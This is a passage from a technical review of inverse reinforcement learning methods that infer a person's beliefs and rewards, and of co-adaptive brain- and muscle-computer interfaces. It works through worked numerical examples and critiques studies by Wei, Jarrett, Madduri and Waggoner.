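    − average of V(s_0)                   value the policy expects from the start, inside T_bel
    + a correction for errors in T_bel along the expert's own paths
```

A strong prior makes T_bel accurate along those paths, so the correction almost vanishes. The believed dynamics then affect the total only through V(s_0), and lowering V(s_0) raises the total. Because the prior heavily penalises distorting the recorded moves, the fitting procedure lowers V(s_0) by making the dynamics as unfavourable as it can everywhere else. The policy trains on these dynamics, in which leaving familiar states leads to bad outcomes, so it learns to stay in them.

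Suppose a traveller can take a road worth 2 or a forest track that nobody has recorded, and takes the road on all ten trips. If the model assigns the track a value of 2 too, V at the start is log(e² + e²) = 2.69, and the chance of ten road trips is one in 1,024. If the model assigns the track a value of −3, V falls to 2.01 and the chance rises to 94%. A policy trained in the second model will almost always keep to the road, which is the right choice if the track is in fact worse.

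Wei and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learned policy's performance J can fall from the expert's in the real world:

```
|J(policy) − J(expert)|  ≤  ε_π/(1−γ)  +  [ γ(C+1)·R_max/(1−γ)² ] · √(2·ε_T)
```

ε_π measures how badly the policy predicts the expert's actions. ε_T is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and fitted dynamics along the expert's paths, and R_max is the size of the largest reward plus an allowance for randomness. The theorem assumes that the policy visits no situation more than C times as often as the expert does. Pessimism may help to keep C small, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will.

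Because of the squared term, even small errors in the dynamics can make the bound large when the person looks far ahead. With γ = 0.99, C = 1 and R_max = 1, total rewards can't exceed 100, yet keeping the second part of the bound below 10 requires an ε_T of about one ten-millionth. The bound shows why accuracy on the expert's paths matters, but it is of little use for predicting how well a policy will do in practice.

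### Nine tests with simulated robots

Wei and colleagues tested the method in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with three robots that have to run or hop. In each test, they gave the computer ten recordings of an expert and a larger set of recorded moves from which to learn the physics. They used three of these larger sets for each robot, for a total of nine tests, and ran each test with five random seeds.

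They tried the full version, BM-IRL, which follows the steps above, and a simpler one, RM-IRL. RM-IRL drops the part of the dynamics update that makes the expert's actions lead to better states, and keeps only the part that makes the policy's own choices lead to worse ones. In both versions, the prior had 100 times the weight of the rest of the dynamics update.

The strongest baseline was the two-stage method from *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng et al., 2023). It fits the dynamics first, then infers the reward while penalising the policy for entering situations where the dynamics are uncertain. The other baselines were CLARE, which also learns a dynamics model, and two methods that imitate the expert without learning one.

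The new versions outperformed the baselines in six of the nine tests and came very close to the best in two more. The two-stage method clearly won the remaining test, on a robot called HalfCheetah. The recorded moves for that test covered little of the expert's behaviour, and Wei and colleagues suspect their method was too cautious there. On the Hopper, most methods scored about the same. BM-IRL had a higher average than RM-IRL in seven tests, but its training was less stable, and its performance could swing between near-optimal and mediocre.

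These scores measure how well the robot moves. They don't test whether the method recovered the expert's reward or belief.

### The expert's belief or the learner's caution

Wei and colleagues call the fitted dynamics the expert's "subjective" or "internal" model. These terms are misleading wherever there are no data, at least for readers who want to know what a person believes.

The traveller's ten trips suggest that they value the road more than the track. The traveller may think the track is a swamp, may know that it is dry but dislike trees, or may never have heard of it. A pessimistic model of the track is one way to reproduce these choices, so optimizing the objective can produce that model whatever the traveller thinks.

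In the robot tests, the border between accurate and pessimistic dynamics also depended on which set of recorded moves the researchers supplied. Each robot had three sets, so the method could infer three different "beliefs" for the same kind of expert. In RM-IRL, the expert's actions affect the dynamics update only through the inferred reward and the policy trained on that reward.

The same pessimism appears in offline reinforcement learning, which has no expert to interpret and trains a policy from a fixed dataset with known rewards. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) describes a standard approach that trains the dynamics with two terms, one that lowers values outside the data and another that fits the recorded transitions. RM-IRL uses essentially the same two terms. In offline reinforcement learning, the resulting dynamics don't represent anyone's belief,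 because the pessimism is there only to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the model.

Along the recorded paths, the fitted dynamics are no better as evidence that the expert is mistaken. A strong λ makes them match the true dynamics there, because the method assumes that the expert is right.

### Describing a decision-maker with three numbers

Researchers who want to understand a person can use a model with far fewer parameters and choose ones that are easy to interpret. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) divides a decision-maker's parameters into those the researcher fixes as a standard and those the researcher infers. In its main example, the researcher fixes the reward and infers how the person's behaviour departs from the best way to pursue it.

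They infer three numbers. The first, α, governs how consistently the person picks better actions. The second, β, governs optimism. The third, η, governs how readily the person adapts to surprising evidence. The optimism rule starts from several candidate models of the world and gives more weight to the ones that would be good news:

```
weight on model T  ∝  (neutral weight on T) · exp( value if T is true / β )
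```

Suppose two models are equally plausible, and the person's prospects are worth 5 under one and 3 under the other. With β = 1.25, the person acts as if the more favorable model were 83% likely. With β = 1,000, the person treats the two as almost equally likely, and with β = −1.25, the person acts as if the more favorable model were only 17% likely. A researcher can therefore read the person's pessimism directly from β, whereas in the robot experiments it was spread across the weights of several neural networks.

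Jarrett and colleagues tested the approach on simulated doctors. Half of the patients were ill, and each test was right 70% of the time. A doctor lost 1 point for each test, gained 10 for a correct diagnosis and lost 36 for a wrong one. After two positive results the chance of illness is 84%, and after three it is 93%. A neutral doctor waited for the third result, but two others tended to diagnose illness after the second. One was an optimist who read too much into each test, while the other read the tests correctly but needed less evidence before deciding.

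Standard IRL assumed that both doctors were fully rational, so it attributed their haste to the reward. It estimated the ratio of the penalty for a wrong diagnosis to the reward for a correct one as 2.70 for the first doctor and 2.60 for the second, with uncertainties of about 0.3. The true ratio was 3.60 for both. Fitting β and η distinguished the two doctors. The simulated doctors followed the same model that the researchers fitted to them, so real doctors would be a harder test.

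The researchers then applied the method to records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, where the decision was whether to order a brain scan. A larger positive β means less optimism:

| Patients | β |
|---|---|
| All | 3.86 |
| With the ApoE4 genetic risk factor | 601.74 |
| Women | 920.70 |
| Over 75 | 2,265.30 |

Clinicians seemed less optimistic about patients in these higher-risk groups, which fits medical knowledge about who is at risk. The differences among the last three rows mean very little. If two equally plausible models differ in value by 1 point, the better one gets a weight of 50.04% when β is 602 and 50.01% when β is 2,265, compared with 56% when β is 3.86.

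Jarrett and colleagues present these numbers as an "as-if" description and don't claim to know how clinicians actually think. The description also depends on the reward they chose, which subtracts 1 point for each scan and adds 2.5 for reaching more than 90% certainty. If one hospital has a long queue for its scanner, its doctors may order fewer scans because of the wait, and this could appear in the fit as a difference in beliefs.

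### From 2024 to 2026

Much of the later work on learning rewards from fixed records aims to make the learned policy or reward reliable and doesn't estimate false beliefs. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses offline reinforcement learning to keep the learner close to the expert's recorded behaviour, which leaves far fewer policies to search. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes such caution as independent of how the reward is estimated, so researchers could add it to any of the methods the note covers. Caution may not always be necessary, since *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) proposes a way to train policies without building it in.

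The lecture note also explains a weakness of the two-stage approach. Under simplifying assumptions, the squared error in the inferred reward has one part that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations and another that comes from errors in the dynamics model. Four times as much data halves the first part but doesn't remove the second unless the dynamics model also improves.

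Two methods avoid fitting a dynamics model. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) infers rewards from cautious estimates of Q without simulating the policy. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) keeps the Bellman equation but learns directly from the recorded moves. Both reduce computation, but neither has a T_bel that an observer could replace with a false belief.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead makes the reward more flexible. It infers a distribution of possible rewards, which can help explain people or animals that care about risk, and it has produced results on neurobehavioural data. A person who avoids a gamble may dislike risk or may believe the odds are worse than they are, so a more flexible reward gives the observer another way to mistake a false belief for a preference.

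*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses an active method that changes the environment in each round and records how the expert acts in it. The method assumes that the expert acts optimally under the new dynamics. A simulated expert can do this immediately, but a person whose joystick now responds differently has to be told about the change or practise first.

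*MA-UITD* (2026) infers the rewards of several interacting agents in continuous environments. It uses observed behaviour to estimate each agent's predictions, then treats those predictions as given when it infers the rewards. The paper leaves joint inference of beliefs and rewards to future work. It also warns that the rewards inferred for places the agents never visited depend largely on the method's settings, and advises interpreting them cautiously until more data are available.

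## 2013 to 2026: when the user's model changes while the machine learns it

Most of the methods so far fit one internal model to a person's whole record of behaviour. This works if the person's beliefs stay the same while the observer collects the data. But people learn from using a device, and if the device adapts to them at the same time, which researchers call co-adaptation, what they have learned soon goes out of date.

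Suppose a user wants to move a cursor 6 cm and expects a gain of 1 cm per unit of push, but the actual gain is 2 cm. They push 6 units and the cursor moves 12 cm. After each trial, the user's expectation moves halfway to the gain they just felt. Meanwhile, the machine, which has the target as an input, calculates from the push what gain the user expected and sets the device to that gain for the next trial.

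| Trial | Gain the user expects | Push | Actual gain | Cursor moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 12 cm |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 4 cm |
| 3 | 1.25 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.2 cm |
| 4 | 1.375 | 4.36 | 1.25 | 5.5 cm |
| After many trials | 1.33 | 4.5 | 1.33 | 6 cm |

They settle at 4/3, which differs from both the user's first belief and the original gain. An observer who averaged the first four expectations into one fixed belief would get 1.28, which the user didn't hold on any of those trials. An observer who kept using the belief measured on trial 1 would also get the user's goals wrong. On trial 2 the user pushes 4 units, wanting to move 6 cm, but this observer would conclude that they wanted to move only 4 cm.

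The machine's adaptation doesn't help here. If the gain had stayed at 2, the user would have overshot by 2 cm on trial 2 and by 0.9 cm on trial 3. With the adapting machine, the user undershoots by 2 cm on trial 2 and overshoots by 1.2 cm on trial 3, because the machine keeps adjusting to an expectation that the user has already revised.

More generally, let the user's expected gain b move a share η of the way towards the actual gain g on each trial, as in a simple version of the trial-by-trial models of arm movement. The machine moves a share μ of the way towards b:

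```
b_next = b + η·(g − b)
g_next = g + μ·(b − g)

The gap g − b is multiplied by (1 − η − μ) on every trial.
If the gap closes, both end at (μ·b_first + η·g_first) / (μ + η).
```

In the table, η is 0.5 and μ is 1. The slower learner has more influence on the final value. If the machine moves only a tenth of the way each time, the user and machine end at 1.83, close to the original gain. If both learn too fast, they never meet. For example, if each fully adopts the other's value, they swap 1 and 2 forever. If both move halfway, they meet at 1.5 after one trial. A machine with a model of how the user learns could get the same result by predicting that the user will expect 1.5 next and setting the gain to that value.

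### Decoders that anticipate learning

*A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces* (Merel, Fox and colleagues, 2013) used this kind of prediction in simulations. It modeled the user and the decoder as two controllers with different information. The user knows the target, sees the cursor and chooses how neural activity should respond to both. The decoder receives some of that activity and estimates the target from it. Both act to keep the cursor close to the target, but the user's objective also penalizes strong neural signals. Without this penalty, the user could overcome any noise by making the signal ever stronger.

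In the basic simulation, each side estimates the other's current rule from recent data and then chooses its own best response. The improved method calculates the best decoder for the current user, predicts how the user would change in response, and adopts the best decoder for that predicted user. This could speed up learning, and seemed most promising when the simulated user expected the decoder to keep changing. Predicting more than one step ahead gave no further improvement and was sometimes worse than not predicting at all.

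Even when each side knew the other's rule perfectly, the simulated user ended up with different neural patterns depending on where it started. Merel and colleagues describe the end point as a Nash equilibrium, a pair of rules where neither side can do better by changing only its own rule. There may be several such pairs.

Real users learn while a decoder changes. In 2014, Orsborn and colleagues combined decoder adaptation with neural learning in a brain-computer interface. *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control* (Madduri, Burden and Orsborn, 2023) reviews studies in animals and humans in which stable patterns of neural activity formed even though the decoder was adapting. How much the decoder adapted also affected how much those patterns changed. The internal models that Golub and colleagues estimated had shifted after a single deliberate change to the decoder,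 but in these systems the decoder could change repeatedly.

The decoder may not need to adapt at all. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, showed that under their assumptions co-adaptation can't do better than the best fixed decoder if the user learns that decoder optimally. De Santis (2021), in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, found an advantage for co-adaptation in simulations where the user learns a workable but not necessarily optimal way to control the device. These results are compatible, because an adaptive interface can make up for a user's imperfect learning. Another reason for co-adaptation, given in *The dynamics of motor learning through the formation of internal models*, is that a fixed decoder can't adjust when a user's condition gets worse.

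De Santis's interface learns which combinations of body movements the user makes most and gives those combinations control of the device. The simulated user, in turn, learns more from movements that have a larger effect on the device. The interface doesn't have to infer the user's goal, but it also can't distinguish a useful movement from a common but useless one.

### Finding a person's optimum without inferring their reward

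Some game-theoretic methods skip the estimation of rewards and beliefs, and use the person's responses to guide the machine. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, asked people to keep a circle on a screen as small as possible. In the simplest version, the person controlled a number h with the mouse, the machine controlled m, and the size of the circle depended on:

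```
cost = ½·h² + ½·m²
```

The person wants both h and m to be zero. The machine can observe h and m but doesn't know the cost. Suppose it starts with m at 0.4 and keeps it fixed for one trial. The person does best by choosing h = 0. In another trial the machine lets m follow the person, so that m = h + 0.4. The person now makes the circle smallest by choosing h = −0.2, which brings m down to 0.2. The machine adopts 0.2 as its new starting value, and the next pair of trials brings it to 0.1.

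In four versions of the game, played by 140 people in total, the machine's estimates consistently approached the optimum and closely matched simulations. Isa and colleagues point out that they chose the cost themselves, but that in most applications nobody would know it.

The method still relies on the person's beliefs. If the person thought that m stayed at 0.4 whatever they did, they would choose h = 0 in both trials and the machine would never improve. Participants could find a good action by trial and error, because they had at least ten seconds to see how the circle responded and the machine used only the last five. Isa and colleagues hope to use the method with exoskeletons, where people try to save energy. A small change in energy use may be harder to notice than a change in the size of a circle.

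Machines can also steer people away from what they want. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, found an algorithm that leads to the machine's optimum even while the person responds optimally to the costs they perceive. In the circle game, for example, if the machine follows the rule m = 2 − h, the person does best by choosing h = 1, which makes m = 1 too. Choosing h = 0 would make m = 2 and the circle larger. An observer who saw only the final choice might conclude that the person likes h to be 1, although the person would prefer 0 and has no false beliefs.

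### Influencing what the user learns

A machine can also try to improve the user's internal model. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian et al., 2023) models how a person learns a robot's dynamics and lets the robot influence that learning through its actions.

In the cursor example, suppose the device works best at a gain of 2 and the machine is meant to teach the user to expect that gain. If it keeps the gain at 2, the user's expectation rises from 1 to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875. If it raises the gain to 3 for one trial, the user's expectation moves halfway from 1 to 3 and reaches 2 after that trial. But this exaggeration works only if the machine has an accurate estimate of how fast the user learns. A user who fully adopts the latest gain would expect 3, which is as far from 2 as the original expectation of 1.

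Explicit teaching can fail too. In an experiment described in Madduri's thesis (introduced below), Sasha Burckhardt showed people a live display of 64 muscle signals before they used those signals to control a cursor. The display was meant to discourage movements that had no effect on the signals, but it confused people and their control got worse.

### An adaptive muscle interface

Madduri and colleagues tested a game-theoretic model on fourteen people who controlled a cursor with their forearm muscles. They described the work in a 2024 preprint, *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. Madduri gives a full account of the experiment in her 2024 doctoral thesis, *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*.

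The simplest version of the model has one muscle signal and a target at a distance of 1. The user's encoder E is how strongly the muscle responds to the target, and the decoder D is how far the cursor moves per unit of muscle activity. The cursor therefore covers a share D·E of the distance. Each side wants to reduce the error but also pays for its own "effort":

```
User's cost:       (1 − D·E)² + λ_E·E²
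Decoder's cost:    (1 − D·E)² + λ_D·D²

At equilibrium:    D·E = 1 − √(λ_E·λ_D)       D/E = √(λ_E/λ_D)   (in size)
```

If both penalties are 0.1, D and E are both 0.95 and the cursor covers 90% of the distance. If the decoder's penalty rises to 0.4, D falls to 0.63 and E rises to 1.26. The user works harder because the decoder is weaker, and the cursor covers only 80% of the distance. Making both D and E negative gives another equilibrium, because the two reversals cancel out.

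Madduri models learning by having each side change its own number in small steps that reduce its cost function. When both penalties are 0.5, the process settles near an equilibrium if each side's step size is between 0 and 1. Neither side's limit depends on how fast the other learns at that penalty value, but it does at other values. If both penalties are 0.1, the decoder's step size can be up to 0.86 with a slow user (step size 0.2), but only up to 0.28 with a fast one (0.8).

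In the experiment, each person wore 64 electrodes and followed an unpredictably moving target in sixteen five-minute trials. The decoder started with random weights in every trial. About every 18 seconds, the computer calculated the decoder D* that would have best moved the cursor towards the target over the previous 20 seconds, with a penalty for large weights. It then mixed this with the old decoder:

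```
D_new = α·D_old + (1 − α)·D*        slow: α = 0.75        fast: α = 0.25
```

The experiment combined two learning rates, two penalties (100 and 1,000) and two starting decoders, and each person tried all eight combinations twice.

| Comparison | Effect on tracking | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or fast decoder learning | Slow learning gave a larger improvement (p = 0.0001) | The estimated encoder changed more within a trial when the decoder learned slowly |
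| High or low penalty | No significant difference (p = 0.33) | The high penalty gave a weaker decoder, a slower cursor and a higher estimate of user effort |
| Different starting decoders | No significant difference (p = 0.67) | Slight differences in the final pairs of encoder and decoder |

These results mostly agree with the model, but the experiment is a weaker test than it seems. Pilot trials had already shown that the fastest decoder made control worse. Madduri also says she chose penalties that would not affect tracking error, so it is unsurprising that tracking error did not differ. The mirror-image equilibrium didn't appear as expected from the model, which she attributes to people's existing preferences for certain movements.

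People responded to the stronger decoder in roughly three ways. Some reduced their effort and kept the cursor at a similar speed, some kept their effort the same and moved the cursor faster, and others changed both. Madduri suggests that these differences may reflect personal preferences. But someone who hadn't noticed that the decoder was stronger would also keep their effort the same and move the cursor faster. The experiment didn't measure what people expected the decoder to do, so it can't separate these explanations.

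Orsborn, a senior author, told Gillam (2026) in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* that the design of co-adaptive interfaces had been "always ad hoc". She called the study perhaps the first to bring game theory into neural engineering, although Merel and colleagues had described the user and decoder in similar terms in 2013. Burden, the other senior author, suggested that such interfaces could encourage rehabilitation patients to make movements that are hard to explain in words.

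### Whose adaptation did the experiment measure?

To follow the users' learning, Madduri estimated a new encoder for each 20-second stretch of data, using linear regression:

```
muscle signals = F0·(target position) + F1·(target velocity)
               + B0·(position error)  + B1·(velocity error)  + constant
```

Waggoner (2026) objects in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* that this approach recovers the joint behaviour of user and decoder, but doesn't in general identify how the user adapts. The decoder affects which errors the user sees, so it can change the estimated encoder even if the user's own rule stays the same.

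Suppose a person's muscle signal equals the position error up to 1 cm and stays at 1 for anything larger. While the decoder is poor and the errors are about 2 cm in either direction, regressing the signal on the error gives a slope of 0.5. When the decoder improves and the errors shrink to 1 cm, the slope is 1. The encoder's estimated slope has doubled, although the person is still following the same rule.

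The regression as printed in the thesis also has a more specific problem. Its inputs include the target's velocity and the velocity error, and the difference between them is the cursor's velocity, which equals the muscle signal multiplied by the decoder. With one muscle signal and a decoder of 2, the regression can predict the signal perfectly as half the cursor's velocity, whatever the person is doing. If the decoder falls to 1, the regression predicts the signal as equal to the cursor's velocity, so the estimated encoder doubles even if the muscle activity is the same.

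Madduri reported this pattern, a weaker decoder with a larger estimated encoder, as evidence that the penalty had increased users' effort. If the argument above held exactly, the estimated encoders would reproduce the cursor's velocity with an R² of 1. In her data the average was 0.75, so something such as a time lag must have weakened the link between decoder and encoder. Some of the apparent increase in effort may still come from the calculation. Comparing the raw muscle activity under the two penalties would avoid this problem.

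### What the proof shows

Waggoner's theorem is correct but too weak to establish the objection. The proof compares a user whose encoder is fixed with one whose encoder varies within each window without changing the regression result. For example, the regression gives the same estimate for a user who responds to an error of 1 with a signal of 2.5 and then 1.5 as for a user who responds with 2 both times.

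This shows that the regression can miss changes within a 20-second window, but not that it can indicate a change when the user hasn't changed. In the proof, the fixed user responds linearly and without noise, so the regression finds the right encoder however the decoder changes, as long as the inputs vary enough. The construction works even if the decoder never changes. The examples with the limited muscle signal and the cursor's velocity support the objection better than the proof does.

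There is also evidence of user learning that doesn't depend on the regression. With the same combinations of decoder settings, people tracked the target better in the second half of the session than in the first. The decoder started every trial from random weights and couldn't carry over what it had learned, so the people themselves had improved. This doesn't show what they learned or how the decoder's settings affected their learning.

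Waggoner also argues that changes in the encoder don't reveal the user's cost function. Even a perfect estimate of the encoder wouldn't be enough to determine it. In Madduri's simple model, the user's best response to a decoder D is E = D/(D² + λ_E), which has the same form as the gain in the earlier joystick example. If the user is wrong about the decoder, the value they believe it has, b, replaces D in the formula. As with Ana, Ben and Cal, people with different beliefs and effort costs can then have the same encoder.

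The encoder describes what the user does, so it is a policy, not an internal model. Madduri's game leaves out b, so it would represent a user who misunderstands the decoder as one with a different cost of effort.

She and her colleagues don't seem to have published a reply to Waggoner. She had already conceded in her thesis that users' real costs may differ from those in the model, and that researchers can define effort in several ways.

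### Adding random changes to the decoder

Waggoner's main suggestion is to make small random changes to the decoder and see how the user responds. In the cursor example, suppose the user and the machine have settled at a gain of 1.33 and the machine no longer adapts. On a randomly chosen trial, the machine raises the gain by 0.2. The user, unaware of the change, pushes 4.5 units as before, and the cursor travels 6.9 cm. On the next trial, with the gain back to normal, the user pushes only 4.19 units. Their expected gain has therefore risen by 0.1, half the change they felt, which gives a learning rate of 0.5.

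Because the computer chose the trial at random, a consistent difference after many such trials must come from the user's response to the change. But the observer still needs to know the user's goal to interpret that response. A push of 4.19 units could also come from someone who still expects a gain of 1.33 but, after overshooting, now aims for 5.6 cm. The same ambiguity between a new belief and a new aim arose when researchers rotated a monkey's decoder.

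The random changes may also affect the behaviour they are meant to measure. In Izawa and colleagues' force-field experiments, people moved differently when the force varied from trial to trial, even though its average strength was the same. Smaller changes would disturb the user less, but separating their effects from ordinary variation would take more trials.

Waggoner also suggests modeling the user's hidden state explicitly and restricting how it can change. One such restriction is the rule that the user moves a fixed share of the way to the latest gain. An observer who assumes this rule could estimate the learning rate from the first few trials in the table, without any random changes. But if the user learns faster from large errors than from small ones, the estimate will depend on which trials the observer uses.

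Waggoner also recommends longer experiments in which the decoder restarts less often, to separate temporary changes in the user from lasting ones. The extra time helps only while the user or the machine is still changing. Once both have settled at 4/3, further trials repeat the same push and gain, so they add no information about how fast either learned.

All these designs are easier to use when the experimenter sets the target. In tasks such as drawing, nobody else knows exactly what the user intends. Madduri describes a project for such tasks, led by Amber Chou, that updates the decoder from the user's eye movements.
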